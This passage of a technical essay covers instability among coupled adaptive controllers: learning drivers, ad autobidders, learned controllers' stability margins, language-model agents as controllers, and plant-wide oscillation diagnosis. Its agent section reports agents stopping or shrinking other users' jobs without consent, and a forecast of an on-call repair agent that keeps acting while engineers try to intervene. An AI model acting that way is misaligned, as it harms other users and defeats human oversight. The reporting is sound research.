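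Just below the limit, the system settles slowly. At 1% below, an uneven traffic split reverses every day, and the imbalance takes 34 days to halve. Above the limit, traffic alternates between two splits forever, and the formula gives their size.

| a for two identical roads | Share on road 1, on alternate days | Average delay per driver, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
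| 8.8 | 25% and 75% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 14% and 86% | 1.50 |
| 16 | 2% and 98% | 1.92 |

When traffic is only 10% above the limit, three quarters of the drivers end up on the same road each day because, as with the hostel showers, everyone corrects for the same error at once.

Traffic behaves worse when the roads differ. If the equilibrium puts 70% of drivers on one road, the limit is a = 9.5. As traffic rises above it, the daily pattern first repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues proved that chaos appears at high enough traffic for every uneven equilibrium. By chaos they mean that there are infinitely many starting points for which the traffic patterns from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. They didn't prove that most starting points behave this way, and at some traffic levels most of them lead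 to a regular cycle instead.

The results also hold for more than two roads, for delays that rise as a power of traffic, and for drivers who differ from one another. But the model assumes that every driver revises their choice daily and knows the delay on every road. Real drivers revise less often and know less, which probably weakens the effect. Navigation programs and load balancers fit these assumptions better.

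The standard proofs that such learning settles avoid the problem by making the step very small. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, note that these proofs scale the step to the largest possible delay, so agents hardly respond to the delays they actually meet. If agents choose steps that suit the delays they experience, they exceed the stability limit. When delay on identical roads grows as the p-th power of traffic, the average delay in the worst case is 2ᵖ times the best possible. This worst-case ratio is 2 for the roads in the table, which approach it as traffic grows, and 16 if delay grows as the fourth power of traffic.

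### Programs that bid for advertising

Advertisers often leave their bidding to programs called autobidders. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at no more than $2 each. The program estimates what each advertising slot is worth to the advertiser and bids that value times a multiplier m. It raises m when sales have cost less than the target and lowers m when they have cost more, so it is a feedback controller much like those that regulate heating. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so when one program raises its multiplier, it raises its rivals' costs, and they adjust their own multipliers in response.

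Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, analysed bidding programs that continuously adjust their bids. They proved that two bidders always settle. Three can fall into a limit cycle, and larger groups can oscillate at several frequencies at once, so that the pattern never quite repeats.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showed that two bidders are enough for chaos if they adjust in rounds. In their example there are two slots, and each bidder values one at 2 and the other at 1. If both bidders use the same m, each wins its favourite slot and pays m for it. The rule is

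new m = m × e^(η(2 − m)),

where η is the step size. Near the equilibrium of m = 2, each round multiplies a deviation by 1 − 2η, so k is 2η and the limit is η = 1. At η = 0.9 the bids settle. At about 1.1, m alternates between 1 and 3, and at 1.5 it is chaotic.

Bidding below one's own value never helps in such an auction. If the programs are not allowed to do so (m at least 1), the chaos disappears and the multipliers end in a regular two-round cycle, even with large steps.

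Anagnostides and colleagues also found chaos in continuous time, where step size plays no part. They proved that autobidders can imitate a wide class of systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaos. They checked by computer that this imitation is also chaotic. This version needs a market with many slots at carefully chosen minimum prices, so it is less likely to arise by accident than the two-bidder version. Both papers prove that ordinary bidding rules can behave this way, but only in models where the same slots return every round with the same values. It is unknown how often real advertising markets do.

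### What an average hides

The usual reply to such results, often correct, is that the agents' average behaviour still converges. In the road model, ln(x/(1 − x)) falls by a(x − b) each day but stays within fixed limits. The daily changes must therefore nearly cancel over a long period, so the average of x converges to b, even in chaos. Paes Leme and colleagues show that if an autobidder's multiplier stays between 0 and B, its average gap from the spending target after time T is at most B/T. A thermostat with integral action has the same property.

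But the argument shows only that errors in the two directions cancel, however large they are. In the third row of the road table, each road carries half the traffic on average but 86% of it every other day. Chotibut and colleagues prove that regret per day is N times the average of (x − b)². Above the limit, regret per day does not shrink to zero, so each driver would have done better to pick one road and stay on it.

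A good average is enough only if the system can carry excesses and shortfalls forward. An advertiser who overspends on Monday and underspends on Tuesday can still meet a weekly target. A server can queue extra requests for the next round, though they wait longer. A power line cannot postpone a voltage peak, and the relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025 reacted to the voltage within seconds, regardless of its average that morning.

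Sometimes even the average misses the equilibrium. In the xy game with a step of 0.1, agents that start at distance 1 from equilibrium are about 145 away after 1,000 rounds, and their average position is 1.4 away. In the linear-quadratic games, the controllers' settings did not average to the equilibrium over a cycle either. The slopes that drive the updates average to zero over the cycle, but they are not proportional to the settings, so the settings need not average to their equilibrium values.

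An autobidder with chaotic bids can also meet its spending target on average and still get less value. In one example, an autobidder facing minimum prices did so, but average revenue and the average value of the slots to the winners were far lower than if its bids had settled. Large swings in m waste money, because the slots that the bidder wins only at high multipliers cost more than they are worth. In another example, with two bidders, chaos left both averages unchanged.

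Low regret does not rule out such behaviour. In general games, the average play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by committing to one fixed action in advance. Piliouras and colleagues constructed no-regret rules under which agents end up playing only actions that are worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. They also found chaos among agents with the best possible guarantee for swap regret, a stricter measure of how much more an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

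### Remedies and their limits

Smaller steps fix failures caused by overcorrection, such as those of the drivers and the two bidders who adjust in rounds. But the right size depends on the total load, and possibly no single agent knows that load. A common solution is to shrink the step in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. The step becomes small enough after about 100 rounds if the load is 10 times what the initial step can handle, and after about 10,000 if it is 100 times. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if traffic keeps growing at the same pace as the step shrinks, the system stays chaotic forever. Smaller steps do not help in the linear-quadratic games or with three autobidders in continuous time.

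Unequal steps do not help in the xy game, because only the product of the two steps matters. Steps of 0.1 and 0.01 still give a spiral that grows by 0.05% a round. If the agents take turns, each seeing the other's latest move, the spiral becomes a closed loop, so they still never settle. Taking turns works better in some other games. Bu (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, proved that two learners reach equilibrium from any starting point if one leads and the other follows. This approach is related to timescale separation and also leaves open who will accept which role. The proof covers only zero-sum games, whereas controllers on a shared system usually have goals that partly overlap.

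Optimistic updates add a forecast. Each agent assumes that the other's last change will repeat itself:

new x = x − 0.1(2y − previous y)

new y = y + 0.1(2x − previous x)

In the xy game, this makes the distance from equilibrium shrink by 0.5% a round instead of growing by 0.5%, so it halves about every 137 rounds. The distance shrinks for any step size below about 0.58.

However, both agents have to make forecasts for the damping to work. If only agent 1 does, the pair circles at a nearly constant distance, which grows by about 0.005% a round. Delay also cancels the benefit. If each agent sees the other's moves one round late, the forecasts only make up for the delay, and the distance again grows by about 0.5% a round. Forecasting two rounds ahead restores the damping, but the agents must know how long the delay is.

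In general games, optimistic rules have so far mainly brought better guarantees about regret. In *Cautious Optimism*, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) let each agent also vary its own pace without knowing the others' payoffs. If all agents do this, each one's total regret after T rounds grows only in proportion to ln T, compared with √T for the best guarantee against a hostile opponent. Leaving constants aside, that is 14 compared with 1,000 after a million rounds. This guarantee limits total regret but does not ensure that behaviour settles. The obstacle in *Homological Barriers* also applies to optimistic rules and to rules with momentum or changing step sizes.

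Memory and randomness get around Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem more directly. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds will reach a pure equilibrium, one without random choices, whenever one exists. Random experiments may be acceptable for prices, but few operators would allow them on a live power grid.

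Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, gave each learner extra internal memory, which it can use to make forecasts, for example. They treated the learners as separate controllers of one system and proved that, for every isolated equilibrium in which every player randomizes over all their actions, some learning rules with this kind of memory converge to it if the players start close enough. For some of these equilibria, the added memory has to be unstable on its own.

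No rule of this kind works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games that differ in which players affect which. Any set of rules that settles at the mixed equilibrium of one game in a pair cannot settle at the mixed equilibrium of the other. A manufacturer that doesn't know which other learners will share the system therefore can't choose a rule that is sure to settle.

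## How learned controllers change stability margins

Engineers usually train a learned controller and freeze its settings before installing it. Neighbouring controllers then interact with a fixed rule, unlike agents that keep adjusting to each other while they run, so control theory's stability tests apply. The important property for the neighbouring controllers is the shared loop's stability margin, which is how much extra gain or delay the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Training may leave a smaller margin than hand tuning would.

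### Gain, phase and delay margins

Suppose a controller corrects an error that accumulates, such as the level in a tank, using readings one minute old:

rate of change of x(t) = −k × x(t − τ), with k = 1 per minute and τ = 1 minute.

Deviations die out as long as the gain k times the delay τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a gain of 1 per minute and a delay of 1 minute, the gain can rise by a factor of about 1.57 before the loop becomes unstable (the gain margin), or the delay can grow by about 0.57 minutes (the delay margin).

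The phase margin expresses the same slack as an angle. It is measured for the oscillation whose size is unchanged by a trip around the loop, which here has a period of 6.3 minutes. A further delay of 0.57 minutes is 9% of that period, or 33°. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes typical requirements as a factor of two in gain and 45° of phase, so this controller would fail both.

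A second firm now adds a controller with a gain of 0.6 and the same delay. On its own, this controller's gain could rise by 162% before its loop became unstable. But adding it to the first controller has the same effect as raising the first one's gain by 60%, to 1.6, which is just over the limit. The combined loop is therefore unstable, although each controller is stable alone. The quantity swings about once every four minutes, and the swings double in size about every 53 minutes.

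Errors in gain and delay that are safe separately can also make a loop unstable together. The first controller's loop stays stable with 30% more gain or with an extra quarter of a minute of delay. With both, the product of gain and delay is 1.3 × 1.25 = 1.63, and the loop is unstable. A disk margin measures the largest disk of simultaneous gain and phase errors for which the loop stays stable. For this loop, the disk allows 46% more gain with no phase error, or 21° of phase error with almost no change in gain, and less of each when both occur.

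Seiler and colleagues describe a feedback loop that has a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of 2, but becomes unstable under a small combined error in gain and phase. Hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this weakness. Automated design searches a much richer set of controllers, and it can improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop more fragile to combined errors. Testing one loop at a time, with the others held at their nominal settings, also overestimates robustness. A multi-loop disk margin allows for simultaneous errors in every loop, but calculating it requires a model of all the loops.

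### The argument that training shrinks margins

A learned controller starts work close to its stability limit, without anyone knowing how close, if four conditions hold. Training rewards performance in one fixed environment, usually a simulation. Fast, steep responses score well there. Other controllers are absent from that environment or follow fixed rules. Developers report the final score but not the stability margin. Adding another controller that acts on the same quantity may then push the learned controller past its limit.

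In the one-line model, a learned controller can lose its stability margin if its readings arrive later in use than they did in training. Suppose a random disturbance hits the quantity every round and training minimises the average squared deviation. With fresh measurements, the best gain k is 1, which cancels each disturbance in the next round. The loop is stable for k below 2, so the reward alone leaves a gain margin of two. If the installed controller gets its readings one round late, the limit falls to 1 and no margin remains.

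If the training had included the delay, the best k would have been about 0.47, and the gain could more than double before the loop became unstable. Two controllers trained separately in this way have a total gain of 0.93 and still settle, but three do not. The harm here comes from leaving the delay out of the simulation, and the reward does not push k towards the limit by itself.

An experiment on a similarly simple system gave a consistent result. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) trained small neural networks to control a single variable. When a network started with a small stability margin, training quickly increased it.

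### Doyle's example

For a linear system with random noise, engineers can calculate the controller that minimizes an average penalty on error and control effort. If that controller measures every variable exactly and acts continuously, its phase margin is at least 60°. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that no minimum margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate some variables from noisy measurements. In his two-variable example, the optimal controller's margins can be arbitrarily small.

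The controller estimates the hidden variable partly by predicting the effect of its own actions, using the system's nominal gain. If the real gain is slightly different, the estimate is wrong, and the controller acts on it.

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Venkataraman and Seiler gave a version of this example to a learning program that had no model of the system. The program tried 30,000 random starting points for the controller's four settings and improved each in small steps. The best result was 8.3% worse than the true optimum.

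| Controller | Gain increase that makes it unstable | Gain decrease that makes it unstable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 0.07% | 2.0% | 0.07° |
| Learned | 1.1% | 3.7% | 0.33° |

The learned controller is slightly more robust, probably because it stopped short of the optimum. Even so, a neighbouring controller that strengthened the loop by 1.1% would make the loop unstable.

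Doyle's example uses extreme costs and noise. Venkataraman and Seiler also tested a more ordinary case, a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Their 25 training runs all produced costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but the gain increase that the disk margin allowed ranged from about 1% to 31%. Controllers with nearly the same cost can therefore differ greatly in how much change from a neighbouring controller they can tolerate.

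In Doyle's example, stronger random disturbances during training make the stability margins smaller. These disturbances come from outside the loop, so they don't train the controller to handle a wrong gain, which is an error inside it. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the controller's output during training by a random factor up to 40% above or below normal. Widening the range of factors increased the margins but worsened the controller's performance.

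### Missing delays and missing neighbours

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, tested a policy trained without delay on a simulated plant controlled through a sticking valve. The plant took 156 seconds to complete about 63% of its response to a change. The policy worked with delays below about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. This weakness is not specific to learned controllers, since two conventional controllers also did worse as the delay grew, and their responses diverged at a delay of 300 seconds.

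Wafi's remedy is a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the plant to remove the delay from the signal the controller reads. With it, performance hardly depended on the delay in the cases tested. But the predictor needs an accurate model of the plant, and a second controller acting on the plant would make the model inaccurate.

Internet congestion control is a better test of missing neighbours. The sending computer runs a program that decides how much data to have in transit. Senders that share a link judge its state from delays and lost packets, which they all cause. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compared three programs trained by reinforcement learning with Cubic, a widely used hand-written one, in 6,270 connections run over 404 hours on an emulated network.

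Orca, one of the learned programs, took nearly all the capacity from Cubic when the link had a small buffer for waiting data. With a large buffer, Orca got almost nothing if Cubic started first, but if Orca started first, the two repeatedly approached an equal split and then moved away from it.

Sage learned from recordings of existing programs, including some that shared a link with Cubic. Under conditions within its training range, it left most of the link's capacity to Cubic. With a buffer smaller than any in its training, its results varied widely from run to run. Mazilu and colleagues also report that, outside its training range, Sage converges slowly and its sending rate oscillates.

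Astraea comes closest to training with neighbours, because its developers trained several copies together and rewarded fairness. Two Astraea connections shared a link almost equally under training conditions, which covered round trips of 10 to 140 milliseconds, but less equally when both had longer round trips. When Astraea shared a link with a different controller, Cubic, it backed off until Cubic held nearly the whole link, because Cubic fills the buffer and Astraea's reward penalises the resulting delay.

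Training with other agents helped, but mainly with agents of the same kind. The experiments measured how the programs divided a link, so they do not give gain or delay margins. In most of the bad cases, one program took over the link and kept it, and only a few showed continuing swings. BBRv3, which is hand-written rather than learned, also starved Cubic when buffers were small.

### Scores instead of margins

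Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026) write in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* that earlier learned autoscalers often oscillate because they overestimate the value of some actions. Their autoscaler uses a learning method that reduces this error, and it can change capacity by only one step at a time. A separate layer smooths each change before applying it.

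The learned autoscaler, combined with a smoothing layer, made 2,488 scaling changes and caused 1,246 restarts, fewer than the alternatives tested. These counts cover one autoscaler on one set of workloads. They don't show how much more delay it could tolerate, or what would happen if a vertical scaler changed the reservations at the same time. The smoothing layer also makes it hard to tell how much of the reduction came from learning.

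*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) points out that a learned controller's total reward does not show whether the system is stable, and offers a way to calculate how likely a policy is to be stable from the number and length of its test runs. According to *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026), an inverter rewarded only for keeping its voltage on target may do so while its internal current keeps oscillating.

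The margins are missing because the usual formulas assume a linear controller, and Wafi notes that engineers cannot simply put a neural network into them. Engineers can instead calculate a margin for small deviations around one operating point, or find one by experiment. Wafi's tests with longer and longer delays were in effect a rough measurement of a delay margin.

### Limits on how steeply a network responds

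A network's slope is the change in its output divided by a small change in its input, so its gain cannot exceed its steepest slope. Engineers can build a network whose slope never exceeds a chosen value, whatever it learns.

In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) studied inverters that each use a neural network to respond to the voltage at their own connection point. They proved that the voltages settle after small deviations if every neural network responds in the correcting direction and keeps its slope below a limit calculated from the grid. In their simulations, neural networks trained without the limit caused large voltage oscillations, and those that kept to it outperformed both the unlimited networks and linear controllers.

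Judging by the grid data in the three-point example, the controller at one point could have a slope of up to 10 and the controller at another up to about 2.1, if each were alone. If both use 80% of those limits, the pair is unstable. Cutting both limits by 27%, to 7.3 and 1.5, keeps the pair stable whatever slopes the controllers use within them. Someone who knows the grid has to calculate these limits, but each network can then train without information about the other.

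Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extended this approach to inverters that share readings over any communication network. The controllers together must never respond to a voltage change in the wrong direction. Each round, every inverter moves only a fraction ε of the way to its network's output, and the theorem requires

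ε < 2 ÷ (1 + L²X²), and at most 1,

where L is the steepest slope and X is how strongly the inverters' output moves the voltage. A steeper network must therefore move in smaller steps. With a single linear controller, the exact limit is 2 ÷ (1 + LX), so the theorem becomes stricter than necessary as the slope rises.

| L × X | Largest ε under the theorem | Exact limit for one linear controller |
|---|---|---|
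| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The theorem uses a simplified, linear model of the grid, so it applies to a real grid only when deviations are small enough. It also assumes that each round's readings are fresh and therefore gives no delay margin.

Wafi gives a slope condition that holds for any constant delay. For a system with one variable, it requires the controller's slope times the system's steady-state gain to be below 1. This is close to the small-gain theorem and has a similar drawback, because a controller this weak cancels less than half of a lasting disturbance. The system must also return to normal without the controller, so the condition cannot cover a tank whose error accumulates.

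### Stability built into the network

Other methods rely on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and that the controller must keep reducing. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together, as two networks with fixed limits on their slopes. These limits make it much quicker to verify that the function decreases under disturbances up to a chosen size.

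Verification matters because a reward that encourages stability does not guarantee it. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* penalises the learner whenever an energy-like measure of the inverter rises. This discourages oscillation, but the trained policy can still oscillate in conditions it did not encounter in training.

Some methods search only among controllers that are guaranteed to be stable. *MAD* (2025) does this partly because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce unstable controllers along the way, which may disrupt training. In *React to Surprises* (2025), the guarantee holds for any reward or training data, so a badly chosen reward gives a controller that performs poorly but is still stable.

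These guarantees usually concern one controller and one system. A stable loop can also have a narrow margin. For example, the loop with kτ = 1.5 is stable, but one with 1.6 is not. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) keeps a loop stable while its network changes by accepting only updates that satisfy a limit on gain. It leaves margins against model errors to later work.

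As with inverters, passivity constraints would suit separate owners better. *Decentralized and Equilibrium-Set-Oriented Stability Analysis and Control for Power Systems* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) requires each device to be passive with respect to changes in its input and output. Each owner works out a region of operating conditions in which its device meets this requirement. If every device operates within its region, the whole grid settles, and nobody has to repeat the analysis when the grid moves to another state within these regions. Adding a local controller can make a device that fails the requirement meet it.

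Yang and colleagues did not test learned controllers. The condition does not depend on how a controller got its rule, but an engineer would have to verify the condition across the whole region, which is harder for a large neural network than for a few equations.

### Language-model agents as controllers

Companies also use language models to run systems, and a model that repeatedly reads reports and acts on them is a controller. Its responses are slow and vary in timing, and its inputs are text. Gain and phase margins are hard to apply to it because they assume that the same measurement produces the same response.

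A learned controller's gain can depend heavily on how its input is laid out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments in which sixteen agents each had one job to send to one of two servers. In one test, server A had recovered from a failure, but the agents' report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. The agents knew that it might recover. With a compact report, 1.4% of the agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried server A. With an expanded report of the same capacities, which gave each server its own timestamp and labelled the figures as delayed, 99.3% did. A gain measured with one layout would be almost no use for predicting how the agents respond to the other.

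The agents also overcorrected together. In a test without any failure, server A could handle six jobs a round and server B two. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten rejected agents then all chose B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. Without these counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. Finished jobs left the system, so the test could not show whether the swings would have continued.

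Hiding shared information does not always help. In the recovery test, request counts let agents see that someone had succeeded at server A. Haiku agents given an expanded report and no hint about recovery missed 19.8% of deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them.

Giving each agent a different number, without saying what the numbers were for, worked better in some models. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with distinct numbers spread their requests and completed more jobs than groups that shared one number. Each server's overall share of the choices barely changed. The gain came from agents no longer making the same choice at once, as with random choice among load balancers.

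Agents that act for different people can also fail by doing too little. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams that had a separate agent for each user. The comparison used five models and 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

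The gap between a single agent and separate agents was largest for the computing budget. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, though runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

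This is strong evidence that separate agents coordinate badly, but the study doesn't report oscillation or runaway. An agent that never acts contributes no gain. The remedies also differed by setting. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, while the budget teams did better with an extra agent to lead them.

Engineers can still measure a delay margin for such agents by making the reports older, or adding agents, until the group starts to oscillate. The measurement would have to cover changes in wording and layout as well as load. When reaction times vary, the loop that opened this section is certain to be stable only if the gain times the longest delay is below 1.5, compared with 1.57 for a constant delay. An agent that usually answers in 20 seconds but sometimes takes two minutes must therefore have a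 gain below 0.75 per minute to guarantee stability.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, treats an on-call agent that repairs live systems as control automation. He predicts an incident in which the agent's repairs make the fault worse. The engineers who step in would then have to deal with both the original fault and the agent's changes, and might have to fight an agent that keeps attempting repairs. This forecast describes a feedback loop in which each failed repair prompts the agent to act again.

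## Finding which loops cause an oscillation

An engineer investigating an oscillating system first has to work out which controllers are responsible. This problem arose early in chemical plants, which typically have between 500 and 5,000 control loops. *Towards Intelligent Control Loop Fault Diagnosis in Process Industries* (Bansal, 2026) cites studies that found 30 to 41% of loops oscillating.

Oscillations spread because modern plants recycle material, reuse heat and keep little in storage, so they have few places where a disturbance can die out. Thornhill and Horch (2006) describe how engineers search for the source in *Advances and New Directions in Plant-Wide Controller Performance Assessment*. Dozens of measurements may swing together because of one sticking valve, a badly tuned controller, a disturbance from outside or two loops that each work properly but disturb each other. Replacing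 a valve won't fix an interaction between two loops, so the engineer needs to know the cause. Testing every loop in turn is slow and can upset the plant.

### Signals that share a period

The search starts with a program calculating the autocovariance function of each recorded signal. For each lag, the program multiplies the signal's deviations from its average by a copy of themselves shifted by that lag, then averages the products. An oscillation that repeats every 20 samples gives high values at lags of 20, 40 and 60. Random noise is not correlated with its own past values, so it shows up only at a lag of zero. The function therefore oscillates with the same period as the signal but with much less noise, and the program calculates the period from the points where the function crosses zero.

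Kariwala, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Detection and Diagnosis of Plant-wide Oscillations*, give the test for whether the swing is regular:

r = T ÷ (3σ)

Here T is the average cycle length and σ is the standard deviation of the cycle lengths. The signal counts as oscillating if r is above 1, which means that T is more than three times σ. Two signals may share an oscillation if their periods differ by less than the larger of their σ's.

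A signal can contain several oscillations, so the program filters it to examine one range of periods at a time. Filtering can make noise look like an oscillation, so Kariwala and colleagues checked any period near the edge of a filter's range against the peaks in the signal's spectrum.

### Two oscillations in a refinery

Thornhill and Horch applied this to ten signals from a refinery, the error and output of five controllers, recorded every 20 seconds. Two of the controllers regulated pressure, and the other three regulated steam flow, temperature and the reading of a chemical analyser. All ten signals had periods of 19 to 21 samples, or six to seven minutes, so the unit seemed to have one oscillation.

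The most regular signal, from the steam controller, had a period of 21.1 ± 1.1 samples (r = 6.4). The most regular pressure signal had a period of 18.9 ± 1.5 samples (r = 4.2). The periods differ by 2.2 samples, more than either σ, so these were two oscillations. Less regular signals would not have been enough to show this. The output of one pressure controller had a period of 18.7 ± 5.5 samples, which is compatible with both groups, and the grouping program put it in the nearer one. Comparing the signals' spectra produced the same two groups, with the pressure controllers in one and the steam, temperature and analyser controllers in the other.

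### Non-linearity near the faulty part

Without outside disturbance, a linear loop oscillates at a constant size only if it is exactly at its stability limit. A steady oscillation therefore often comes from a nonlinear part, such as a valve that sticks and then jumps. The resulting wave differs from a smooth sine curve because it contains faster components, at a half or a third of the main period, whose timing is locked to the main oscillation. Tanks and pipes smooth these components out as the oscillation travels, so the most nonlinear signal is usually the one closest to the cause.

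In one test for non-linearity, a program makes copies of the signal that have the same spectrum but scrambled timing, then checks whether the original differs from them by more than would be expected by chance. Another test computes the bicoherence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the timing of one frequency component follows from the timing of two others.

In the refinery's steam group, the test found non-linearity in both signals of the steam controller and in the output of the temperature controller, which sets the steam controller's goal. The fault was indeed in the steam loop, where condensed water collected in front of a plate in the flow sensor until there was enough to siphon through, then began to collect again. The analyser's controller, some distance away at the top of a column, was oscillating only because the disturbance had reached it.

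The pressure signals showed no non-linearity. Changing the set point (target value) of one pressure controller made both pressure loops oscillate, so Thornhill and Horch suspected that the two controllers were interacting. This evidence is not conclusive, because a single badly tuned loop that disturbed its neighbour would have the same effect. Switching each controller to manual in turn would distinguish the two explanations. If the oscillation requires both controllers, it should die out whichever one is in manual.

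Non-linearity tests can also point to the wrong loop. A controller that reacts to an outside disturbance sometimes amplifies the fast components of the oscillation, so the signal with the most of them is not always the source. The tests can also blame a healthy valve when the interaction is unstable, because the oscillation grows until the valve reaches its limit and clips the wave.

### Tracing the direction by plant layout

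The plant's layout narrows the search further. In *Root Cause Diagnosis of Plant-wide Oscillations using the Adjacency Matrix*, Jiang, Patwardhan and Shah list which controllers' outputs directly affect which other controllers' measurements. A program follows these links to find every loop that each controller can affect, directly or through other loops. If the oscillation started in a single loop, that loop must be able to affect all the others that are oscillating.

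At a plant of the Eastman Chemical Company, only two of 14 loops passed this test. One of them had a sticking valve, which plant tests confirmed was the cause. At a Mitsubishi Chemical plant in Japan, 19 of 28 loops were oscillating, and the plant's layout narrowed the candidates to a pressure loop and a level loop. Kariwala and colleagues had tested the same plant for non-linearity and found sticking valves in that pressure loop and in a temperature loop, so the pressure loop was the only one that both methods identified. The plant's staff had blamed the model inside a supervisory controller, but that was unlikely because the oscillation had hardly changed when operating conditions did.

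The method assumes that an oscillation starts in one place, but an oscillation caused by two interacting loops does not. Each loop can reach the other, and therefore everything the other can reach, so the layout doesn't show which one is the source. It can still rule out an interaction, because two loops cannot destabilise each other unless each has a path to the other.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy looks for direction in the data instead. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined it as how much better one can predict the next value of a signal X by also knowing the current value of a signal Y. In its simplest form,

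T(Y→X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) × log₂[p(x′ | x, y) ÷ p(x′ | x)],

where x and y are the current values, x′ is X's next value, p(x′ | x) is the probability of x′ given x, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. The unit is bits. If Y is a series of fair coin tosses and X copies each toss one step later, T(Y→X) is 1 bit and T(X→Y) is 0. If X copies only nine tosses in ten correctly, T(Y→X) falls to 0.53 bits.

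Streicher and Sandrock (2019), in *Plant-wide Fault and Disturbance Screening Using Combined Transfer Entropy and Eigenvector Centrality*, describe what this requires in a plant. The program has to try many delays, because changes take time to travel through the pipes. Their estimates became stable only above about 2,000 samples. Unrelated signals never give exactly zero, so the program repeats the calculation on 19 scrambled copies of the data and accepts a link at the 95% level only if the real value exceeds all 19 results. With 500 signals, there are 249,500 ordered pairs to check, and 20 calculations per pair makes about 5 million for a single delay.

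Thornhill and Horch report that transfer entropy succeeded in a joint study by the oil company BP and University College London. None of the signals was non-linear, but transfer entropy put the variables of a recycle stream in the order that material flows through them. This pointed to the recycle as a whole rather than any one loop, which suggested a more advanced control scheme.

Transfer entropy is harder to interpret when loops affect each other. Some studies subtract T(X→Y) from T(Y→X) and treat the sign of the difference as the direction of influence. The difference is about zero both for two loops that affect each other equally and for two unrelated loops, so an engineer looking for an interaction needs both numbers. Very regular oscillations are also a problem, because the method relies on small irregularities and a regular signal's own past already predicts it. In one of Schreiber's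 examples, a chain of linked elements settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and the transfer entropy was zero although the elements were still linked.

Schreiber also warned that both signals may be responding to a common trigger. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy does not measure a flow, because it attributes to one signal influences that cannot be assigned to either alone. For example, suppose the next value of X is 1 if the current X differs from a coin toss Y, and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from Y to X is then 1 bit, although Y alone does not help predict the next X.

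### Progress since 2006

British process engineers polled in 2005 said the most common causes of oscillation after non-linearity included controller interaction, poor tuning and recycles. Thornhill and Horch found little academic work on diagnosing controller interaction from routine data alone and listed it as an open problem, although they could already locate non-linear causes with a good chance of being right the first time.

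Most of the later progress has been on other causes. Naghoosi (2016) developed ways to tell a badly tuned controller from an outside disturbance, and worked on analysing interactions. Bansal's 2026 thesis ranks a plant's signals by how strongly each one leads the others, multiplied by how much it varies. In 443 simulated cases, the top-ranked signal belonged to the faulty loop 94% of the time when the fault was random noise and 89% when it was a regular swing. An older method based on the signals' spectra did better on regular swings, at 96%. On a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant, Bansal's ranking put the faulty loop first in only 57.5% of cases with regular swings.

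Bansal added a single fault to an otherwise stable plant in every test except one, which had two faults. These tests therefore cannot show whether the ranking would recognise two faultless loops that are unstable together, and a method that must name one signal cannot give a good answer in that case.

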